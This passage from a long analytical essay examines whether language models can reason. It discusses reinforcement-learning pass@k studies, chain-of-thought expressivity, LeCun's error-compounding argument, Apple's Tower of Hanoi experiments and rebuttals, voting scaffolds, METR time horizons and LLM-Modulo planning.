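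The tuned models did better at k = 1. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model during GRPO training on Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems. All scores below are percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
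|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the held-out problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. The early loss is small, and whether it appears at all depends on the algorithm. Of the six algorithms Yue and colleagues compared, three left pass@256 on these problems slightly above the base model's. So short training runs seem to leave a model's range about the same, while longer ones seem to narrow it.

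The tuned models also solved almost no problems that their base models missed. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and its tuned version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a stretch of about 50 coding problems, a base model solved 23 and its tuned version solved 20, all but one of them among the 23. Lucky guessing doesn't explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to 25 GSM8K problems that a base model rarely solved, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them.

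By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model across the range of k.

Skeptics can cite all this as evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing fundamental. But if it only brings out reasoning that was already there, it is hard to maintain that a text predictor cannot reason. The base models in the mathematics tests had no scaffolding, and one with 7 billion parameters solved about two-thirds of a set of competition problems within 256 attempts.

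*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) later repeated the result with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *What Broke & Why*, another later study, found much the same in a 30-problem test at pass@64, where the base model solved 20 problems and the tuned model 19. The tuned model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed, so the developers cancelled a longer training run.

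*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model could solve each one within 64 attempts. But GSM8K is easy, so it is poorly suited to detecting new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the network's internal representations and concluded that training had changed the model's final choice of output but had left its representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

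### Can pass@k fall while a model learns?

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling average can hide new abilities. Suppose a model solves a training problem once in eight attempts. If that reflects its true success rate, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already indistinguishable from 100%. More training on the problem can't improve that problem's pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's range of approaches and so make it worse at other problems. Most updates in ordinary training come from problems like this one.

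Researchers tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began to solve some of them early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before. When the researchers then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. There were no correct attempts for the model to imitate, so this training could only push it away from its mistakes.

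Chen and colleagues turned this into a method that concentrates training on unsolved problems. It kept most of the gain in pass@1 and matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. On three of them the improvement was 0.4 points or less. On the fourth, the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. The experiment is good evidence that developers can avoid the losses, but much weaker evidence of new abilities.

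Those losses matter to anyone building a scaffold. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts help most on problems that a model solves only occasionally. A tuned model can therefore do better when it answers once but worse as part of a system that searches through many answers.

### Evidence for new abilities

Mingjie Liu and colleagues' *ProRL* (2025) was the best-known early reply to Yue and colleagues. Its recipe is to train for much longer, on a wider variety of tasks, and to periodically reset the reference model from which the drift penalty is measured. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Liu and colleagues found lasting gains in range on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others. *What Broke & Why* did not try this recipe and says that its result does not rule it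 out.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories, so no model could have been trained on solutions written in it. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a certain sequence of colours.

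Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve the model, because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions. When they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for roughly another 450 steps and then rose sharply, until the trained model solved every test puzzle.

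A skeptic could reply that the model already knew how to program and only had to learn an unfamiliar notation. Sun and colleagues think the puzzles also require strategies unlike those of ordinary programming. But the model needed help from people who understood the puzzles and had to find training it could learn from. Partial credit failed on a harder family of puzzles. Preparing the model with easier families worked when the preparation involved matching patterns but failed when it involved comparing numbers.

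Other evidence comes from models that use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions that needed two searches, where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 within 64 attempts and the base model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics, which the training did not include, the two models also differed on six problems, with each solving three that the other missed.

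The comparison with fine-tuning is more convincing. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, and its score on the two-step questions fell to 73. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned one missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned one solved. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

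### New skills from old ones

Both sides of the dispute may be right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making the simple steps within them more reliable. If a model gets each of a problem's 20 independent steps right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 12% of the time. The base model could already do every step some of the time, but for practical purposes it couldn't solve the problem.

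It is less clear whether models learn to combine the steps. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made models good at separate mathematical skills, but they usually failed when a problem required two of them together. Sun and colleagues got better results with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on single complications, such as a moving box or gravity, their model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as those in which the balls repeat their path perfectly.

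The training data seem to matter a great deal. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems for training and then tested models on chains of three. Training on the pairs instead of the original problems raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could take a model from two-part chains to chains of three to five, but only if the model had first seen some two-part examples in fine-tuning. Without those examples, the model did not improve at all, even though it had the individual skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) concludes that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

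The *Manufactoria* experiment makes it hard to argue that reinforcement learning can *never* teach a language model something it couldn't already do. The studies also establish that ordinary, fairly short training on mathematics mostly makes small models more reliable. They don't show how far this applies to the leading commercial models, because the largest models compared have 32 billion parameters and no study compares a leading model with its own bare version.

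### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, objects to starting from a model trained to predict text. In a 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he argued that intelligence requires a goal, and that predicting the next token isn't one because the prediction changes nothing in the world. A model trained on text learns what a person would say in a given situation, while an animal, or a program that learns chess by playing, learns what happens when it acts. The chess program loses when it makes a bad move, but when a bare model gives bad advice, nothing happens that could correct it.

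An obvious reply is that reinforcement learning supplies the missing goal. Patel suggested that imitation could at least provide a *prior*, a starting point that experience then improves. Sutton replied that without a goal, no output is right or wrong, so there is nothing for the model to have prior knowledge of. He added that, in his experience, researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, and methods that learn from experience eventually overtake theirs. He accepted that a system looking for a proof has a goal, but he considers mathematics closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves.

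Sutton's argument about priors seems weak. Once a developer adds a reward, there *is* a right answer, and pretraining measurably affects how often the model finds it. Yue and colleagues note that there are vastly more possible texts than moves in Go or Atari games, so a language model that started from scratch would almost never earn a reward. GRPO can't learn without any successes, so the later learning depends on the prior that Sutton dismisses.

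His historical argument has more support. Yue and colleagues call the pretrained prior a "double-edged sword" because attempts that depart far from it are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training mostly rewards attempts that resemble what the model already writes. They suggest training models over many rounds of interaction with an environment, and cite an essay in which Sutton and David Silver call for an "era of experience".

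Zhai and colleagues' result gives both sides some support. On the same problems, learning from outcomes worked better than imitating experts, as Sutton would expect. But the model that learned from outcomes had first been trained to imitate human text, and this did not prevent it from learning. The result does not address Sutton's demand that a system keep learning after deployment.

### Work that no program can score

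No program can check whether a negotiation went as well as it could have or whether an essay was worth reading. Developers can use human rankings for such work, but a reward model only approximates its raters' judgments, and it can't evaluate a long-term plan better than they can. It therefore matters a great deal whether training on tasks a program can check also improves performance on tasks it can't.

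Dwarkesh Patel and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, debated how broadly training transfers in the August 2026 episode *Ryan Greenblatt* of Patel's podcast. Greenblatt expects broad transfer if models are trained in a huge variety of simulated environments where they have to work out what is going on, manage limited resources and learn quickly from feedback. He thinks such a model could learn process engineering on the job at the chipmaker TSMC, much as today's models learn a task from their prompts.

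Greenblatt roughly estimates that a 2026 model can learn as much about a large, unfamiliar code base in an hour as a person would in a few weeks, though it would still know much less than someone who has worked on it for two years. Models from early 2025 or earlier could match perhaps a day of human study. The example shows rapid learning, but in a field where developers can check almost everything.

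Dwarkesh doubts that the skill will transfer that far. He attributes much of the recent progress to an industry that spends billions of dollars turning expert judgement into examples and training environments. Models became good at coding because they trained in coding environments, and he sees no equivalent for running a company or persuading Congress to pass a bill. He thinks a very bright graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do.

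Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data, and that environments have improved mainly because developers have a better idea of what to build. Dwarkesh answered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. That is a fair reply, since spending shares don't show what would happen if the data disappeared.

Greenblatt thinks the best evidence of transfer is that models have improved greatly since GPT-4 even at tasks that are hard to check, including essay writing. He may well be right about the improvement, but it could have causes other than transfer. Over the same period, developers also improved pretraining, collected more human feedback and bought expert examples, any of which could have produced better essays.

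Controlled experiments of transfer are scarce. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes one by Huan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning did. The survey warns against concluding that such training produces general reasoning. Zhai and colleagues found no transfer from search to mathematics, as their search-trained model solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems within 64 attempts, the same number as its base model. Both results concern small sets of abilities. Researchers also usually measure abilities with benchmarks that have answer keys, so an experiment can show transfer from mathematics to other checkable tasks but provide little evidence about tasks such as negotiation.

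Greenblatt thinks that even if transfer is poor, AI could transform the world through research on chips, robots and AI itself, where more of the work is checkable. That would not satisfy OpenAI's definition of AGI unless the research also led to systems that could do most other jobs. Dwarkesh points out that developers also need a way to tell whether a new model has acquired the uncheckable skills. They can ask people to judge its work on real tasks that last a few days, but a trustworthy verdict on a job such as running a company might take years.

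## Written-out reasoning and the accumulation of errors

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards works largely by changing a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model that has to answer at once can do only a fixed amount of work in sequence, and writing out its reasoning removes that limit. But if an answer depends on thousands of written steps, a single wrong one could spoil it.

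### What a model can work out in one pass

Most language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, and the calculation for one token can draw on the tokens before it. A longer input therefore adds parallel work but no sequential steps. The number of layers limits the sequential steps, and it is the same for a hard question as for an easy one.

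To work out the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of swaps (first and third, second and fifth, and so on), people follow the swaps one at a time. A model that has to answer immediately must get through the whole list in a fixed number of layers.

It could do better than one swap per layer. If each round of work merges neighbouring instructions in pairs, a list of 1,000 shrinks to 500, then 250, and after ten rounds a single rearrangement remains. But a million swaps need 20 rounds, and longer lists need more, so this method eventually outgrows any given network. Complexity theorists suspect that no efficient method works in a fixed number of rounds, though nobody has proved it. (With four cups or fewer, such a method exists.)

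Formally, this limit is stated in terms of TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with gates for AND, OR, NOT and majority vote. Earlier work, summarized in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), showed that a transformer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰. Under standard assumptions, this class excludes tracking five cups and deciding whether a network of one-way roads contains a route from one town to another.

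The limit no longer applies if the model is allowed to write down the order of the cups after every swap. In each pass, it then has to read the latest order, apply one swap and write the result, which takes only a few layers. The written text serves as memory between passes, and for a thousand swaps the model has to write the order a thousand times.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of steps when its input is n tokens long.

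| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and still not the road-network problem |
| About n | The cups, and any other process with a fixed set of states |
| About n² | The road-network problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the class P: problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

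Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result by another route in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute whatever a circuit of T gates can, provided its internal vectors grow slightly with the length of the input. Roughly speaking, it writes the output of one gate at a time. The written steps replace layers, since such problems would otherwise require a proportionally deeper network, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes.

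A bare model can also write out intermediate steps, because it works by sampling text. The limit on what a model can compute in a single pass applies only to answers given without such steps, so it gives little support even to the claim about bare models.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist. In Guerzhoy's terms, this answers an objection about representational capacity but not objections about learnability. Merrill and Sabharwal specify the weights by hand, for a transformer that differs slightly from commercial ones. For example, its attention mechanism ignores some tokens and attends equally to the rest. The proof does not imply that training on text would produce those weights, or that a trained model would write the useful steps when it needed them.

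Li and colleagues provide some evidence about learning. They trained transformers of different depths on large amounts of synthetic data for four tasks, including a version of the cups problem. On the three tasks that theorists believe to be inherently sequential, networks without written steps either needed many layers or failed, while those with written steps needed only a few layers to succeed. But the latter were trained on many examples of exactly the right kind of working, which webpages rarely provide.

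The theorems also don't account for the computing resources required or for mistakes. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. If a problem needs n³ steps and the input has 1,000 tokens, the model has to write a billion tokens, and the proof assumes that every one is right.

### The case that errors multiply

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models is about that last assumption. Suppose that each step is wrong with probability e, that mistakes are independent of one another, and that any mistake ruins the result. The chance of a correct output of n steps is then

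P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of making no errors is about 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000. LeCun concludes that generating text one token at a time needs a fundamental redesign, and he favours systems that plan with a learned world model.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on what counts as a step. Most tokens in a passage have several acceptable alternatives, so a model that writes "large" where a textbook has "big" has made no mistake. The steps that matter are those that later work relies on, and a long answer may contain only a few dozen.

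LeCun's calculation also makes the strong assumption that errors are independent. Suppose that a model makes no mistakes on half of all problems and makes mistakes on 2% of steps in the other half, so that its average error rate is 1% per step. Its chance of completing a 100-step problem without a mistake is 57%, compared with 37% in LeCun's calculation. For 1,000 steps it is 50%, compared with 0.004%. For a given average error rate, mistakes lower the chance of success less when they cluster in certain problems than when they are spread evenly.

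An early error may also make later ones more likely, because a model conditions each step on everything it has written so far. A long input may make the model less accurate in general. If either happens, the error rate rises as the output grows, and success falls faster than the formula predicts. The independence assumption can therefore fail in either direction, depending on the model and the task.

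The assumption that errors cannot be undone is the weaker of the two. A mathematician writing a long proof makes many mistakes and corrects most of them. If a model with a 1% error rate per step catches and repairs 90% of its errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. If it repairs 99% of them, the chance is 90%. Self-correction makes longer outputs feasible, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with length unless the model catches a growing share of its errors as tasks get longer.

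*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, compares models that answer in one go with models that can check and revise their work along the way. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 28.6% of 84 puzzles in one go and 33.3% with checks, a gain of four puzzles. The gain reached 30 percentage points for a model that did not reason at length before answering. This suggests that models already catch some of their mistakes in the chain of thought, though the samples are small.

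### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the most widely discussed test of whether reasoning models can sustain a long calculation. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger one piece at a time:

- In *Tower of Hanoi*, the solver moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
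- In *Checker Jumping*, n red and n blue checkers change places along a row with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In *River Crossing*, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.
- In *Blocks World*, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times without tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move.

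On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed completely, the model began to write less reasoning, even though it had plenty of tokens left.

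Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. In both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. This is surprising if the hard part of a puzzle is finding the method.

The sudden collapse in success on the Tower of Hanoi as disks are added is less surprising if the hard part is making hundreds of moves without a slip. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so with a constant error rate per move, it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time with five disks would succeed about 81% of the time with six, 66% with seven, 43% with eight, 19% with nine and 3% with ten. The model is no worse at any individual move, even though the drop looks sudden on a graph.

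DeepSeek-R1's results fit this picture quite well. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which implies an error rate of about 0.7% per move. At that rate, it would solve about 3% of the nine-disk puzzles, where Shojaee and colleagues report a collapse. They object that random sampling isn't the main cause, because R1 also collapsed when they made it always choose its most probable token. That rules out unlucky draws, but a model's most probable token can be wrong. They also point out that with ten disks, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100 of roughly 1,000. An error rate of 1% would produce the same result, since the first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average, however long the puzzle.

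A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in a ten-disk tower but failed within 50 in a twelve-disk one. It almost always solved a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed at a River Crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution, typically after about four moves. Small errors have little chance to build up over so few moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing. Another likely reason is that River Crossing requires search, since a legal move may lead to a dead end, while in Tower of Hanoi a simple rule gives the next move.

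### Marcus and the critics

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus wrote that the results confirmed his argument since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He also took them as support for Kambhampati's view that a model's written reasoning is less than it appears. He noted that a bright seven-year-old can learn Tower of Hanoi with practice and that Herbert Simon solved it with AI in 1957. If a billion-dollar system can't solve it, he argued, the chances that models like Claude or o3 will reach AGI "seem truly remote".

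Marcus concedes one weakness in the argument, that many people also fail with eight disks. He answers that people invented computers for just this sort of task, and that AGI ought to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable standard, but a language model that writes and runs a short program for the puzzle meets it, at least in this case. Marcus considers this possibility and replies that models don't write such code reliably enough.

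The best-known criticism of the experiment is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, makes three main complaints.

The most damaging criticism is about River Crossing. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing on impossible puzzles. They have since dropped those cases, and they reply in their revised paper that the models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable, so this mistake affects only part of their evidence.

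Lawsen also argues that models cut their answers short because the full list of moves would be too long. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Each move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not 13. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before that point, and an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models misjudge how much room they have, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) similarly interprets the decline in reasoning as the model abandoning tasks that seem impractical. This could explain why the models write less, but not why they make illegal moves within the first 100, because a model that gave up early would produce a short list of correct moves.

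The third complaint is that the format tested the wrong thing. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they usually produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate, but the models' success is unsurprising because the algorithm is so famous.

Lawsen presents this as a rebuttal, but it is consistent with Apple's own experiment. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving the models the algorithm wasn't enough, and Lawsen found that the models already knew it. Together, these results suggest that the models understood the method but could not carry it out step by step for several hundred moves. That is certainly a failure of reliability, but whether it is also a failure of reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined.

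### What a tool would change

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compare a model that uses a tool to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and is testing whether the student understands. They also doubt that a model could be trusted to write complex code if it can't follow a sequence of steps.

Their first point is fair for a claim about models, but it means their results can't support the scaffold claim. An engineer who needs an integral can use a correct answer regardless of who or what understands it. The second point is an empirical prediction that has not held up well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already writing useful software in 2025, although it could barely solve the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi by writing out the moves.

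Some tools do much less than run a program. The interface in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) lets a model move one disk at a time, blocks illegal moves and reports the new position after each move. The model no longer has to remember where the disks are, but it still has to choose every move. The interface may not make the puzzle easier, because it removes one possible advantage of Apple's format, in which a model could recite a complete solution from its training data. Someone who says a model failed "even with tools" needs to specify whether the tool kept track of the position or solved the puzzle.

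### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). Every move came from GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without a separate reasoning mode, rather than from a program.

They gave each move to a fresh run of the model. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold collected several replies to the same prompt and treated them as votes. It accepted an answer once that answer was k votes ahead of every alternative, then passed the new position to the next run. It also threw away any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format,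 because such replies were often signs of confusion.

To see why voting is so effective, suppose that each vote is correct with probability p, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it must contain w + k correct ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer wins by k, and the probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is more probable than the second by a factor of

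[p / (1 − p)]ᵏ

This factor doesn't depend on w, so it is the same for every such pair of sequences and therefore for the whole contest. With p = 99%, the odds in favour of the correct answer are 99ᵏ to 1, so the chance of accepting a wrong move is 1/(1 + 99ᵏ).

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1.00 |
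| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Each additional vote in the required lead makes a mistake about 99 times less likely and adds only about one vote per move. A puzzle with a thousand times as many moves would have roughly a 90% chance of success with k = 5. In general, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues needed only k = 3, because GPT-4.1 mini had an error rate below the 1% assumed here. At k = 3, an error rate of up to about 0.36% gives at least a 95% chance of completing the puzzle.

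LeCun's formula still applies to this system, with the error rate after voting in place of the model's own. It also explains why the subtasks have to be tiny. If each vote covered 100 moves, only 37% of the votes would be right from start to finish. If each covered 1,000, only about one in 23,000 would be right, and the wrong ones would mostly disagree with one another, so the scaffold would have to collect an enormous number of replies before any answer built up a lead. The number of replies needed grows exponentially with the number of steps in each subtask.

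The result is strong evidence that errors in a long computation need not accumulate, even when the unreliable component is a language model. Engineers have long known this about other unreliable components, and digital communication depends on it.

### When voting fails

Voting corrects random errors, but if the model gives a particular wrong answer to a prompt more often than the right one, more votes make the result worse. Suppose that at one position in the puzzle, the model gives the correct move 40% of the time and the same wrong move 60% of the time. If the scaffold requires a lead of three votes, it will accept the correct move only 23% of the time. One such position in a million could ruin the whole solution.

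Meyerson and colleagues saw signs that errors were correlated. If errors had been independent, they would have expected at most one or two moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. They found many more when they kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies reduced the number, and the run succeeded, although one move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. They suggest that rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, would make errors less correlated. That should help with errors caused by the prompt's wording, but much less with a falsehood that all the models learned from the same sources.

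The other limitation is that people had already divided the task into steps. Tower of Hanoi splits into decisions of the same kind, a few lines of text describe the entire position, and correct answers to the same question are always identical, so a program can count them as votes. The prompt also supplied the strategy, though this helped less than it may seem, because the models tend to suggest the same one when asked. A historian writing a book has none of these advantages. She doesn't know the steps in advance, each chapter depends on much of what she has read, and no two good drafts are alike.

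Meyerson and colleagues call this the difference between *execution* and *insight*, and say that their experiment tests only execution. In a preliminary follow-up, they had models divide a task into simpler parts and vote on the proposed divisions. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, another task with a well-known method. Their suggestion that present models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" to build superintelligent systems goes far beyond this evidence. Their scaffold is also specific to one puzzle, so the result does not refute the claim about general-purpose scaffolds.

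### Tasks that take people hours

Most real work lies between these two cases. It has no ready-made list of steps, but workers can usually notice and fix their mistakes. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has the best-known data on such tasks, most of which involve software. It records how long skilled people need for each task, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. A model's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which this curve passes through 50%. It measures how difficult a task is, and the agent may finish much sooner than a person would.

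METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update with a larger set of tasks, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 60 minutes. The same model could hardly move eight disks in Apple's tests. In METR's tests it worked inside a scaffold that let it run code and read the errors, so it could usually correct its mistakes. Horizons rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

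LeCun's formula is compatible with this trend, because the length of task a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69/e. Cutting the error rate e to a tenth makes this horizon ten times as long. The formula would impose a ceiling only if e stopped falling, and METR's figures show no sign of that up to early 2026. An online analysis, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

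Someone who delegates work usually needs better than a 50% chance of success. METR therefore also publishes an 80% horizon, which, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, comes from the same curve and is always much shorter. In February 2026, the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. (The 50% figure given above is lower, at 12 hours, because METR corrected its method in March.) If a job consisted of five separate tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, and nobody checked the work in between, the whole job would succeed only about a third of the time.

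The size of the gap is also evidence about how agents fail. If an agent had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work, as LeCun's formula assumes, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be 4 hours 40 minutes, more than four times the actual estimate. So the agent failed at short tasks more often than the formula predicts, and its success rate declined more gradually as tasks got longer. The most likely explanation is that some tasks contain an obstacle the agent can't get past, whether they take a person one hour or ten, and others don't.

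This makes long tasks more feasible than LeCun's argument implies, but high reliability is also harder to reach by voting. An agent that fails because of something it can't do will usually fail again if you rerun it.

The estimates become much less certain as they get longer. Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough. It lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". That entry dates from 8 May 2026, the page's latest logged update as of 6 October. METR's tasks can therefore show that agents often complete work that takes a skilled person a day, but not yet how quickly success declines on projects that take weeks.

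## External checkers and the dispute over planning

The agents in METR's tests could run their code and read the errors. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, thinks language models need outside checks of this kind for any problem that has to be solved correctly. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model can't reliably produce a working plan by itself and can't tell whether a plan works. They still value it as a source of plausible suggestions on almost any subject, and they propose pairing it with a *sound* checker, one that never accepts a wrong plan.

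They attribute the weakness to "approximate retrieval", in which a model recalls something that resembles a plan without working out how the actions affect one another. A wedding plan recalled this way can look fine because nobody carries it out word for word, but a robot's plan fails as soon as one action undoes something that a later action needs.

### Propose, check, return the faults

Kambhampati and colleagues call their scaffold *LLM-Modulo*. Blocksworld, a standard test problem in planning research, shows how it works. A hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another or unstack it, but it can only lift a block with nothing on top. Suppose a blue block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one.

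1. The scaffold gives the model the rules, the starting position and the goal. The model proposes picking up the orange block and stacking it on the blue one.
2. The checker simulates the plan. It rejects the first action, because the blue block is on top of the orange one.
3. The scaffold adds this fault to the prompt and asks again. The model now proposes unstacking the blue block, picking up the orange one and stacking it on the blue one.
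4. The checker accepts the first action and rejects the second, because the hand is still holding the blue block.
5. The model adds the missing action, putting the blue block on the table. Every action is now legal and the goal holds at the end, so the scaffold returns the plan.

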